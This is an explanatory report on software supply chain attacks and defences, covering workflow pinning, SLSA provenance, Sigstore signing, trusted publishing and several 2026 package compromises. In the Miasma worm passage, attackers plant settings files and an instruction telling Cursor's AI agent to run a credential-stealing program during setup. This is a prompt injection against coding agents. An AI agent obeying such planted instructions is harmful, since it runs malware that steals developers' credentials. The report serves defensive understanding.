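Few projects pin their actions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) analysed 382 workflows and found at least one action pinned to a hash in only 6.3 per cent of them, and in 2.7 per cent of those from Python projects. *github actions security in python packages* (2026) reports a larger scan, run in May 2026, of the repositories behind PyPI packages. It counted 102,235 repositories with excessive permissions, 85,774 with unpinned actions and 7,025 with dangerous triggers. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) used language models to grade a small sample of 95 workflows against a checklist, and compliance was lowest for permissions, at 4 per cent.

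These studies examined workflow files. Branch protection and required review are set outside those files, so the studies give no adoption rate for either. The PyPI counts are also an upper limit on what attackers could exploit, because a setting may block an attack that the workflow file would allow.

Many projects fix a security weakness in a workflow on the main branch but leave the old version on branches for earlier releases, from which some users still build. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined 474,490 release branches in 24,238 projects that had fixed a weakness on main. The weakness remained on 47.3 per cent of these branches, or 74 per cent of those that contained the workflow file. Where the fix pinned an action, the action was still unpinned on 91.6 per cent of the relevant branches.

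The rate was about the same for branches with changes in the previous six months, so abandoned branches do not explain this result. When projects did deliberately carry a fix over, the median delay was 243 days.

### Settings files that run commands

Other files in a repository can run commands on a developer's machine. Editors and coding agents read a project's settings files when someone opens its folder, and these files can include a command to run at that moment, such as one that installs the project's dependencies. Anyone who can change such a file may be able to run commands on the machine of every colleague who opens the project.

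A worm called Miasma exploited this on 3 June 2026. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, the same commit reached five repositories belonging to one developer within 49 seconds. The commit's title described a routine update, but the commit added a credential-stealing program and settings files to start it. Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI would run the program when a session began, and the editor VS Code would run it when the folder was opened. For Cursor, an AI code editor, the attackers wrote an instruction for its agent to run the program as part of setup, a form of prompt injection. They also changed the project's test command to start the program.

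SafeDep, a supply chain security company, found the same settings in 123 repositories. It considers this a minimum, because GitHub's search covers only default branches.

The attackers needed write permission. SafeDep suspects that a script used a stolen personal token, because the commits were unsigned and went straight to the main branch, but it has not confirmed how the attackers got in. Required review would have stopped a direct push only if the rule applied to administrators, since the token probably belonged to the repositories' owner. In Microsoft's durabletask repository, the attackers used a contributor's stolen token and hid the commit in a dormant branch, which a rule protecting only main would not have covered.

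GitHub then disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations, as described in The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. One of them held an action that other projects run in their pipelines. OpenSourceMalware's *miasma blight reaches microsoft 73 repos disabled in 105 seconds* reports that every workflow referring to the action's v1 tag stopped working. Pinning the action to a commit hash would not have helped, because the repository was unavailable.

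The usual defence on a developer's machine is a trust prompt. SafeDep first wrote that opening an affected folder was enough to run the malware. Its follow-up, *Config Files That Run Code*, added that in most cases the tool first asks once whether to trust the folder, and that developers click through without reading. It gives no figures for how often they do so. Because the prompt appears only once, even a careful developer who has already trusted a project may get no new warning when an update adds a malicious settings file.

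Rules about files can stop such a change earlier. SafeDep advises reviewers to treat unexpected files in these settings folders as signs of an attack. The team can also name code owners for the folders, as it does for workflow files. Those rules protect only the team's own repository, so a developer opening a stranger's project still has to inspect its settings first or open it on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

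### The cost of review

A developer who works alone has no one else to review her changes. In a team of five, an urgent fix may have to wait until a colleague is free. Putting one developer on the bypass list removes the delay, but an attacker who steals that developer's token can then skip review too.

Review by a second person forces an attacker to control two accounts or get a malicious change past an honest reviewer. Both are possible, and the attackers behind LiteLLM's October 2026 release had stolen enough access to both submit and approve it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations, who found it very hard to judge from a single commit whether a harmful change was deliberate. They saw review and similar safeguards as the foundation of many security efforts, but difficult to scale. The meeting shows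 what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how many attacks review prevents.

AI-written changes add to reviewers' load because the same number of people have more code to check. The practitioners worried that reliance on model output weakens review, and that poorly controlled tools produce more than people can check. Reviewers also become harder to count. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account and the developer who assigned the task approves it, only one person has looked at the code. A team that wants two people to see each change needs approval from someone else as well.

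For the team of five, a reasonable compromise is to require an owner's approval for changes to workflow files, settings files and release scripts, and to allow quicker review of other files. Those three kinds of file change less often than ordinary code, and a bad edit to them can expose credentials immediately. However, quicker review makes a malicious line in the agent's own code more likely to get through. The practitioners suggested highlighting changes that give software new abilities, such as accessing the network or starting other programs. A reviewer could then check those changes closely even when there is too much code to read line by line.

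## Build machines, their secrets and proof of origin

After a team reviews and merges a bug fix, the build pipeline turns the source code into the container image that runs in production. Nobody reads the image line by line, so an attacker who controls the runner, the machine that performs the build, can add malicious code after the review without touching the repository. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malware in updates to a network management product. The malware opened backdoors in thousands of companies and the US government, as Chaudhuri and colleagues recount.

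### One build from start to finish

Suppose a merge to the main branch starts a build of the coding agent. GitHub starts a runner from a disk image that contains an operating system and common tools. The runner downloads the source code and receives secrets, such as the password for the container registry. It then installs the Python packages that the agent needs, either from PyPI or from a cache of files that earlier runs saved to speed up later ones. Finally, it runs the tests, packs everything into a container image and uploads the image.

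These steps often form a single job, so they share one runner. Installing a package can run its code, so a malicious dependency may be able to read secrets meant for other steps. Hiding the secrets in the build log doesn't prevent this. *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* (Benamou, 2026) describes a worm that searches the memory of the runner's own software for values marked as secret.

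The dependency could also change the agent's code after the tests pass, or leave an altered file in the cache for a later run. The image would then differ from the source the team reviewed, and the log might contain nothing unusual.

### Limiting what a malicious step can reach

If every job gets a fresh runner that the platform destroys afterwards, malware cannot remain on the machine to infect the next job. GitHub's hosted runners work this way, but a team that uses its own machines has to set this up itself. Caches weaken the protection because they carry files from one fresh runner to another.

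In May 2026 attackers exploited a cache in this way against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. The attack began with a workflow that ran an outsider's code under the pull_request_target trigger, according to SLSA (2026), an account from the project behind a widely used build security framework. That code planted altered files in a cache that the release workflow later restored. The malware then ran inside the release job, took a short-lived identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish to npm. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. A separate release cache that outsiders' runs could not write to would have stopped the attack.

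A pipeline should release each secret only to the step that needs it. LiteLLM's security scanner could read the project's publishing credential because every step shared one environment. Limiting a secret to one step may not be enough, since a program that an earlier step leaves running could read it from memory. It is safer to build the image in a job without publishing rights and give the registry password to a separate job that only uploads the finished image. A malicious package could still corrupt the image but not steal the password.

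Another control blocks the runner's outbound traffic except to a list of approved addresses. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, recommends a tool for this from StepSecurity, which published the analysis. The malware in that attack downloaded a program from GitHub and contacted GitHub's API, and Benamou found that it placed stolen data in public GitHub repositories. Most GitHub pipelines need some access to GitHub, and a list that approved all of GitHub would have let this traffic through. Benamou also found that the malware quits when it detects StepSecurity's tool, which helps the tool's users only until attackers remove that check.

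A stricter approach is to download all the dependencies first, check their hashes and then disconnect the runner from the network during the build. Malware among the dependencies then can't fetch more code or send secrets out, though it can still alter the image. The team has to know every file the build needs in advance, which can be a lot of work if its build scripts download things as they run.

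### Repeating a build to check it

Outsiders can check a build by repeating it only if it is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce an identical file. Developers have to remove incidental differences between builds, such as in timestamps or the order of packed files. If malware altered the file on the original runner, its hash will differ from that of a rebuilt copy. Comparing hashes won't detect a malicious compiler or dependency that all the builders use.

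SLSA (2026) also recommends rebuilders, independent parties that build packages from source and distribute their own copies. A rebuilder working from TanStack's source would not have used the poisoned cache, so its users would have received clean packages.

Rebuilding gives no such protection when the source code is malicious. In July 2026 attackers stole a bot's token from AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing message-based software interfaces. Microsoft (2026) reports that they inserted malicious code into the source files and that the project's legitimate release workflows then published the results. Anyone who rebuilt those commits would have reproduced the malware.

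Chainguard supplies packages that it has rebuilt itself. Its *AsyncAPI supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the company did not serve the malicious versions because they failed a comparison with the project's source. Such a comparison works only if it uses the source that the maintainers approved, not the attackers' commits.

### What a provenance record contains

Most users never repeat a build, so they depend on a record from the machine that performed it. This record, called provenance, is a statement of where, from what source and by what process an artefact was built. It is one kind of attestation, which is a signed statement about an artefact, tied to the signer's identity.

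The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Google created this framework in 2021, based on its internal practice, and later gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The table follows SLSA's description of the format and shows what each field could contain for the team's container image.

| Field | Example for the coding agent | How to use it |
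|---|---|---|
| Subject | The image's name and SHA-256 hash | Confirm that the hash matches the file |
| Build type | A link to the description of a GitHub workflow build | Use it to interpret the other fields |
| External parameters | The repository, branch and workflow file, which users of the platform can choose | Check every value and reject unexpected ones |
| Internal parameters | Settings that GitHub chose for the runner | Optional; useful for debugging or repeating the build |
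| Resolved dependencies | The exact source commit and the hashes of the base image and packages | Use it to trace ingredients, but expect gaps |
| Builder identity | GitHub's hosted runners | Accept it only from a signer entitled to vouch for that platform |
| Run metadata | The run's number, start time and end time | Optional; useful for finding the logs |
| By-products | A hash of the build log | Optional; useful in an investigation |

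External and internal parameters differ in who can set them. An outsider or a team member may be able to influence an external parameter, so whoever verifies the record has to compare that parameter with an expected value. The platform sets the internal ones, and a verifier who accepts the record already trusts the platform.

The list of dependencies may be incomplete even at SLSA's highest build level. The format also omits direct communication with build caches, which it treats as covered by the builder's identity. A poisoned cache like TanStack's may therefore be missing from the record.

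When the list does include a dependency's hash, the team can use it to detect a moved tag. Docker makes tools that build container images, and according to its documentation, their provenance records the hash of every base image. If the build recipe names a base image only by its tag, the team can later check whether the tag still points to the same image.

### What the SLSA build levels rule out

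A provenance record is only as reliable as the machine that produced it, so the current SLSA specification, version 1.2, grades build platforms and practices. The table summarises the levels in SLSA's *Build* track.

| Level | Requirement | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing | Any tampering |
| L1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned or incomplete | Some honest mistakes, such as a release from a commit missing from the main repository | Easy forgery of the record |
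| L2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the provenance | Undetected changes to the file after the build, if users verify it | Tampering during the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates runs from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Most tampering during the build, including by insiders or with stolen credentials | Malicious source code, malicious dependencies and flaws in the platform |

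Users who required L2 provenance from LiteLLM's pipeline would have rejected the malicious releases of March 2026, because the attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI and could not have supplied that provenance. The malicious release of October 2026 would probably have passed the same check, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed it.

A SLSA level applies to one artefact, not to its dependencies. The team could build its image at L3 and still include a package with no provenance. SLSA recommends judging each dependency separately, which is a large task for an agent with hundreds of them.

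Several reports described the malicious TanStack packages as having valid L3 provenance. SLSA (2026) disputes this and places npm's built-in provenance at L2, because the platform did not isolate the builds. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but its L3 rules do require that one build cannot poison another's cache and that build steps cannot reach the signing secrets. Developers who want L3 on GitHub have to run their build through a shared workflow that they do not control. This protects against a developer who tampers with the build, but it means trusting whoever maintains the workflow.

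Version 1.2 of SLSA added a track for source code, which records whether review rules and branch protection were in force when a change entered the repository. A track for the build environment is still in draft. It would require provenance for the disk image that starts the runner and a comparison of the machine's initial state with known good values. These checks would expose a tampered starting image, but according to SLSA, malicious software with high privileges inside the runner might get around them.

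### How Sigstore signs a build

A project that signs its releases with one private key for years has to protect that key for years. Sigstore, a free public signing service, replaces it with a key that the build uses once:

1. The release workflow generates a new pair of keys and obtains an identity token from the build platform. The token identifies the repository and the workflow.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to this identity for a few minutes.
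3. The workflow signs the file's hash or its provenance with the private key, then discards the key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and the certificate in a public log.

Anyone can later verify the signature with the public key in the certificate. The certificate will have expired by then, but the log entry proves that the workflow signed the file while the certificate was valid.

The user must also compare the identity in the certificate with the one they expect. Anyone with a suitable account can get a valid Sigstore signature for their own malware, so checking only that a signature is valid isn't enough. The team should accept only signatures from its own release workflow.

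The log combines its entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had saved the earlier root could detect the change. To prove that an entry is in a log of *n* entries, the log needs to supply only about log₂ *n* hashes (about 30 for a billion entries), from which the user can recompute the root.

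Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the public log also makes it harder for a rogue insider to secretly sign a release in the company's name. This works only if someone at the company watches the log. The team may prefer a private signing service for its private repository, since a certificate in the public log can reveal the repository's name.

Short-lived keys do not protect against malware inside the release job. In the TanStack attack, the malware took the genuine identity token and used it to obtain a genuine certificate, so the signatures were valid.

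### Checking provenance before software runs

Provenance protects nobody unless a person or program checks it and can refuse the file. Google does this with Binary Authorization for Borg, a set of controls over what may run on Borg, the system that manages its production machines. Google first designed them against insiders, and against outsiders who had taken over an employee's computer. Chaudhuri and colleagues list the conditions that Google's policies enforce:

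- several people have reviewed and approved the code changes
- an approved build system, hardened against tampering, produced the artefact
- auditors can identify all the source code that went into it
- the build system recorded the provenance in a way that exposes later changes
- no single person can change the settings of the job that runs the software

Google introduced these controls gradually. Its build service now signs detailed provenance by default, so most developers do not have to do anything extra.

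The five-person team could do something similar on a smaller scale. Before its servers start a new image, a program could check that the image's hash matches the one in its provenance, that GitHub's hosted runners built it, and that the source came from the main branch of the team's repository. The program should refuse any image without provenance, or an attacker could avoid the check by leaving it out. The team also has to restrict who can edit this policy or switch it off in an emergency.

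Checking every dependency in this way would take a lot of work. SLSA (2026) describes a shortcut in which a trusted verifier examines all the evidence about an artefact and signs a summary of the result. Users then check only the summary, but they depend on the verifier's judgement.

### Provenance for training and fine-tuning

The same format can describe how the team fine-tuned its model. The subject would be the hash of the new weights, the external parameters would include the training settings, and the dependencies would include the original weights, the training code and the datasets. Repeating a training run exactly is much harder than repeating a software build, so this record may be the best available evidence of how the team made the model.

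In 2024 Google was adopting the SLSA format for its models. Its signed record ties each model to the service account, an account for a program rather than a person, that trained it. An insider who overwrites the weights cannot then pass off the altered file as the original. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to collect the rest of the history:

- **Logging in the training software.** The libraries that read datasets and save checkpoints record each file they handle. This misses files that a training run reads or writes by another route.
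- **Searching infrastructure logs.** Storage systems may log every file access, but engineers often find it hard to match those entries to particular models and datasets.
- **Running the job in a sandbox.** The job declares its inputs and outputs in advance. The sandbox records each of them and blocks access to anything else. This gives the best record, but everyone in the organisation has to use it.

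The sandbox is the closest to an L3 build and the hardest to achieve, because training takes a long time and may need specialised hardware. Google had also not decided how much detail to record about data. Recording a dataset's address takes little space but does not show whether its contents later changed. Hashing every record would let an investigator check whether the training data included a particular example, but it would take far more resources.

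Even a complete provenance record would not show whether the data was harmless. If someone poisoned a dataset before the team downloaded it, the record would accurately list the poisoned file. The record would be most useful later, when the team learned of the poisoning and needed to find every model trained on that data.

### The npm release of August 2026

On 28 August 2026 an attacker published ten malicious versions of @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, an npm package that generates code for web applications. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) puts the package's downloads at 671,000 a month. The attacker did this without stealing an npm password or a GitHub token.

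The project did not properly restrict who could start a release. Its release workflow ran when a maintainer pushed a version tag, but also when anyone posted a set phrase as a comment on a pull request, because it did not check the commenter's role. The workflow then downloaded the code from the pull request and installed its dependencies in a job that could obtain a publishing token. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore run code with the project's permission to publish.

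All ten compromised versions of the package had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The provenance correctly identified the project's repository and release workflow. Benamou points out that this showed where the job ran, "not that the job was clean".

Users might still have caught the malicious releases with a stricter policy that accepted only builds from version tags. GitHub runs a comment-triggered workflow from the project's default branch, so the releases' provenance probably referred to that branch instead of a version tag. TanStack's provenance contained no such clue, because the repository, workflow and branch were all the expected ones. But both of TanStack's release runs failed and new packages still appeared on npm. SLSA (2026) estimates that an alert for this combination would have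 detected the attack within minutes.

L3 isolation would have stopped the cache poisoning at TanStack, but probably not the August attack, because the August workflow itself fetched the stranger's code. Even a well-isolated platform would have built that code as instructed. But complete L3 provenance would have had to list the pull request among the external parameters, where a strict verifier could have detected it.

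Other attackers obtained valid provenance by changing the source before the build. On 1 June 2026, attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add malicious commits without review. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected npm packages, all with valid provenance. The AsyncAPI packages of July also had valid provenance. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance. A policy that also required proof of source review could have blocked the Red Hat releases, provided the attackers could not fake the review.

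The maintainer of the August package fixed the workflow by removing the comment trigger and restricting installations to the versions in the project's lockfile, a list of exact dependency versions. According to SafeDep's timeline, the malicious versions were on npm for up to three hours, and the attacker published five of them after someone had publicly reported the first ones. Chainguard reports that someone had flagged AsyncAPI's vulnerable workflow 58 days before the attack on that project, but nobody had merged the fix.

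## Who may publish a release

A package registry must check whether the sender of each upload may publish under that package's name. It takes no part in the project's code review or build. If the five-person team publishes part of its coding agent as a small library on PyPI, it can keep a long-lived token and send it with each upload, or it can use trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from a build workflow that the team has registered.

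### Two ways to authorise an upload

A maintainer logs in to PyPI once to create a token, then stores it in the build pipeline or on a laptop. The token can cover a single project or every project its owner may publish.

Trusted publishing replaces the stored secret with an exchange between the build platform and the registry. It relies on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one online service confirm an identity to another. PyPI introduced it in 2023, and npm made it generally available in July 2025. On npm, a maintainer registers the repository and its owner, the release workflow's filename and, optionally, an environment (GitHub, 2025). An environment is a named group of GitHub settings that can restrict a job to certain branches and require someone's approval before it runs.

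Each release then takes five steps:

1. The release job asks GitHub for an identity statement. GitHub signs a short-lived one that names the repository, the workflow file, the branch or tag, the event that started the run and the registry it is meant for.
2. The job sends the statement to the registry, which checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient.
3. The registry compares the identity in the statement with the one the maintainer registered, and refuses the request if they differ.
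4. If they match, the registry issues a publishing token for that project. On PyPI it is valid for 15 minutes.
5. The job uploads the files with this token, and the registry accepts the release.

| | Long-lived token | Trusted publishing |
|---|---|---|
| What the project has to keep secret | The token | Nothing between releases |
| Who can upload | Anyone who has the token | Any job that runs under the registered identity |
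| How long a stolen credential works | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Minutes |
| What an attacker needs | A copy of the token | Control of the release job, the workflow file or the registered name |
| What users can check | Nothing about where the file came from | A signed record of the repository and workflow |

Switching to trusted publishing takes some work. philna.sh (2026) reports that npm's documentation left out or obscured some of the steps needed to switch. At launch, npm's version worked only on build machines hosted by GitHub or GitLab, so projects that ran their own build machines still needed tokens. Maintainers of many packages also had to configure each one separately until February 2026. That month, GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) announced a command that configures several packages at once.

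After switching to trusted publishing, the team must also revoke its old tokens. PyPI still accepts them, so a thief could use a token forgotten on a laptop to publish a release.

### How package worms spread

Many people who install packages also publish them. A worm like the one TeamPCP released on npm in March 2026 can therefore use victims' publishing tokens to infect more packages, whose users may have tokens too.

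A worm's spread depends on how many new packages each infected package infects. If the average is two, a single infected package leads to 1,024 new infections in the tenth round alone. If the average is one half, it leads to only about one more infection across all later rounds. A registry can therefore stop a worm without protecting every project if it removes enough of the tokens the worm could find.

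The first Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in September 2025. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. Shai-Hulud 2.0 followed in November, and Datadog counted 796 infected packages. This second worm ran before a package finished installing, so it could steal credentials even if the installation failed.

GitHub responded by restricting npm tokens. In December 2025 it revoked the remaining "classic" tokens, many of which had no expiry date. Under rules introduced that autumn, a token that can publish lasts seven days by default and 90 days at most, and a login from the command line lasts two hours. Publishing requires a second login factor, but maintainers can create tokens that skip this check for automated builds, where nobody is present to complete it.

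These rules mostly prevent attackers from using stolen tokens long after the theft. A worm can publish within minutes of finding a token, so even a seven-day lifetime gives it enough time. Jeff Williams, a security specialist interviewed by ReversingLabs, calls trusted publishing the biggest improvement because it removes long-lived tokens. He adds that neither measure solves the problem of malicious insiders or compromised maintainers.

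PyPI still allows long-lived tokens. In June 2026, during a wave of attacks called Hades, someone used a stolen long-lived token to upload two malicious versions of the package pantheon-agents. Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h* reports that the project's source repository was clean and places the attack in the same family as the Mini Shai-Hulud worm.

Mini Shai-Hulud also spread through projects that had adopted trusted publishing. The blog Security Unlocked reported that it reached more than 170 npm and PyPI packages in one week of May 2026, and that it compromised the devices of two OpenAI employees. Both 2025 outbreaks reached more packages, but the figures come from different organisations and do not include the machines that installed the packages.

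At TanStack, the malware used a stolen identity token to upload packages itself, which, according to SLSA, bypassed the workflow's own conditions for publishing. Those conditions were only instructions to the job and were not visible to npm. A condition can therefore hold against malware inside the job only if GitHub enforces it before issuing the identity statement or the registry checks it.

### Which branch may publish

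In the June 2026 attack on Red Hat's npm packages, the attackers published from a throwaway branch without touching the protected main branch. Proulx (2026), writing for Boost Security, explains that this worked because npm checked the workflow's filename but not its branch. The packages' provenance correctly recorded the throwaway branch, but nobody checked it.

The fix is to fill in the optional environment field. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* estimates that this takes about five minutes per package. The team would create a release environment in GitHub, allow only the main branch or version tags to use it, and give the registry its name. A job on another branch could still get an identity statement, but the statement wouldn't name the environment, so the registry would refuse it.

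The registry checks only the environment's name, so the protection depends on the rules the team sets in GitHub. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could loosen those rules. The environment wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack by itself, because the stolen identity came from a release job on the expected branch.

### The npm matching flaw of October 2026

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed that npm had been checking only a repository's name, in the form owner/repository, until a package's first successful release through trusted publishing. Before that release, npm ignored the permanent numbers that GitHub gives every repository and every owner and includes in the identity statement. Those numbers stay the same when the name changes.

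GitHub often lets someone else take a name after its holder gives it up. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing but renamed, transferred or deleted the repository before publishing that way, anyone with a GitHub account could create a new repository under the old name. They could then add a workflow with the registered filename and get a valid publishing token for the maintainer's package without stealing a password, token or account.

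Bloom found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way, with over a million monthly downloads between them, an average of only several hundred each (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Bloom's count excludes names that GitHub has retired, which include those of repositories with more than 100 clones in the week before the owner's account was renamed or deleted.

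The researchers tested the whole attack on their own package and repositories. The resulting release had valid provenance, which named the repository that had claimed the old name. A user who compared only the repository's name could therefore have made the same mistake as npm.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. The fix came on 2 October (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). A new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity, and changing the repository means starting again with a new 48-hour period.

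This shortens the time when a bare name is enough, but doesn't eliminate it. According to Zorz, GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether GitHub also tied older configurations to permanent identities if they had already been used to publish. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

At the same time, GitHub also stopped npm from accepting identity statements from workflows started by a comment on an issue or pull request, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). npm already refused them from workflows started by the risky pull_request_target trigger. The new rule would have blocked the August attack on @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, in which a stranger's comment started the release workflow. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on TanStack, where the identity statement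 came from an ordinary release run.

### The agent-framework releases of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, the PyPI package for Microsoft Agent Framework. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. The framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents and combining them in workflows, and the package has about 190,000 downloads a month.

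Both versions contained a program that stole credentials whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing used the framework. The framework still worked normally because both versions installed Microsoft's genuine core package.

Nobody has publicly established how the attacker got the right to publish. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis from the cloud security company Wiz, found signs of a direct upload:

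- the project's GitHub repository had no tag or release for version 1.26.1
- the main branch did not contain the malicious code
- version 1.26.1 lacked the source archive and the matching core package that Microsoft normally publishes with each release

A stolen PyPI token would explain all of this, and Microsoft had already had one stolen that year. In May an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, another of its Python packages, within 35 minutes. StepSecurity found that the attacker had used genuine publishing credentials and bypassed the build pipeline. The contributor account used in that attack was used again in June to spread the Miasma worm, possibly because Microsoft had not replaced all of its credentials. Read has found no link between durabletask and the November releases.

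The news site The Register suggested instead that someone had broken into an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* notes that nobody else has confirmed this, and that by 22 November Microsoft had still not explained how the attacker got access. What would have prevented the attack depends on which explanation is right. Trusted publishing, with all old tokens revoked, would have left no PyPI token to steal, but it would have protected much less against an intruder who could change the release workflow and its settings.

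According to StepSecurity's analysis, quoted in *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Markovic, 2026), PyPI had already quarantined version 1.26.1 when the attacker uploaded 1.26.2. Removing a malicious file does not revoke the uploader's permission to publish. Freezing new uploads to the project until its owners had replaced their credentials would have prevented the second release, but it would also have delayed a genuine fix.

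Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected each malicious version within three minutes, but Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* estimates that users could install one or the other for about 45 minutes.

The damage may also have been small. The malware sent the data it stole to a free web service that stores a limited number of messages, and Wiz confirmed that the service captured at most 50. Each message could still contain working credentials for cloud accounts, build pipelines and registries.

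Besides relying on stored secrets, the malware in version 1.26.2 requested identity statements from GitHub that it could exchange for access to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Trusted publishing uses the same kind of exchange. StepSecurity has no confirmation that any of these requests succeeded. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Markovic that a build system able to request new access tokens "is itself a credential". A team that moves to short-lived tokens therefore has fewer secrets to protect but still has to control which code runs in the jobs that can request those tokens.

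### Approval, stronger logins and limits on uploads

Registries receive too many releases for people to inspect each one before publication. PyPI reports 700 to 800 new projects a day, and npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, according to GitHub. Registries mostly check who is uploading and rely on scans and reports to find malware afterwards. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers and automatically quarantines a project when it receives enough of them, as happened with the Telnyx package.

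A survey of 18 supply chain compromises from 2024 and 2025, by the open-source maintainer Filippo Valsorda, gives some idea of which further controls would help. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about these attacks, lists the causes of the 18 compromises. The last column of the table matches each cause with the control that addresses it most directly.

| Cause | Incidents | Control |
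|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5 | Hardware keys or passkeys |
| Stolen long-lived credentials | About 5 | Trusted publishing |
| Workflows that outsiders could trigger | 4 | Safer triggers |
| A maintainer handing control to someone untrustworthy | 3 | Approval by a second maintainer |
| An expired domain that someone else registered | 1 | Cancelling email addresses on expired domains |

No single control covers as many as a third of the 18 incidents in the survey. The sample is too small for precise shares, and the survey predates the 2026 attacks that stole identity tokens from release jobs.

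**Human approval.** With a release environment, GitHub can hold the publishing job until a named person approves it. Until then, the job cannot get an identity statement for that environment, so malware that starts the workflow has to wait too. As with code review, urgent fixes are delayed, and a developer who works alone has no one else to ask. Approval also does little if the reviewer sees a routine version number and approves without looking further. Even a careful reading of the source would not have exposed TanStack's poisoned cache. The rule applies only to uploads that go through GitHub, so anyone who has a forgotten PyPI token can bypass it.

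**Hardware-key login.** PyPI has required a second login factor for publishing since the start of 2024. A one-time code meets this requirement, but an attacker can trick a maintainer into typing the code into a fake login page and then use it on the real site. A hardware key prevents this by signing a challenge tied to the address of the site being visited, so a response given to a fake page won't work on the real one. Maintainers have to buy a key, preferably with a spare, and projects need a plan for someone who loses both. Passkeys stored on a phone or computer give similar protection against phishing without the purchase.

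Neither safeguard helps once an attacker controls the maintainer's computer, because malware there can wait for a genuine login and then use the open session. In March 2026 attackers released malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package with 101 million weekly downloads, after a social engineering campaign against one of its maintainers. In September the security team of Rust's package registry warned of fake video calls in which the caller persuades a maintainer to install a program or run a command.

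Password recovery can also undermine a strong login. If a maintainer's email domain expires, a stranger can register it, receive the maintainer's messages and reset the password. This happened to the PyPI package ctx in 2022. PyPI now stops trusting an address when its domain enters the expiry process, and did so for more than 1,800 addresses between early June and mid-August 2025.

**Limits on old releases.** Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old. A release can consist of several files, such as builds for different operating systems, and maintainers could previously add more at any time. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. Users who had pinned that version might then have installed the file, although a lockfile with hashes would have rejected it. Seth Larson, who announced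 the rule, knew of no attack that had used this method.

The rule makes more work for projects that used to add builds for a new version of Python to an existing release. They now have to publish a new version number, even when the code is the same. The rule also does not stop attackers from creating new versions, as they did with LiteLLM, Telnyx and agent-framework.

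## Letting outside packages in

Until a registry removes a malicious release, a team depends on its own rules about which packages and versions its machines accept.

Suppose the team's coding agent decides it needs a library for reading spreadsheets. It runs pip, Python's standard installer, with the library's name, as a developer would. Pip finds the package, picks a version, downloads and installs it, then does the same for everything the library depends on.

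| Step | What the installer does | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Asks one or more registries for the name | The name belongs to an attacker | A private mirror with an approved list |
| Choice of version | Takes the newest version that the project's rules allow | The newest version is malicious | A lockfile, with a cooldown for updates |
| Download and hash check | Fetches the file and compares its hash with the recorded one, if there is one | Someone has swapped the file | Hashes in the lockfile |
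| Installation | Unpacks the file and may run scripts from it | A script steals credentials | Install scripts off by default |

### Who owns the name

Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry and get everything else from a public one. If a stranger registers an internal package's name on the public registry, an installer that searches both may choose the stranger's package. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

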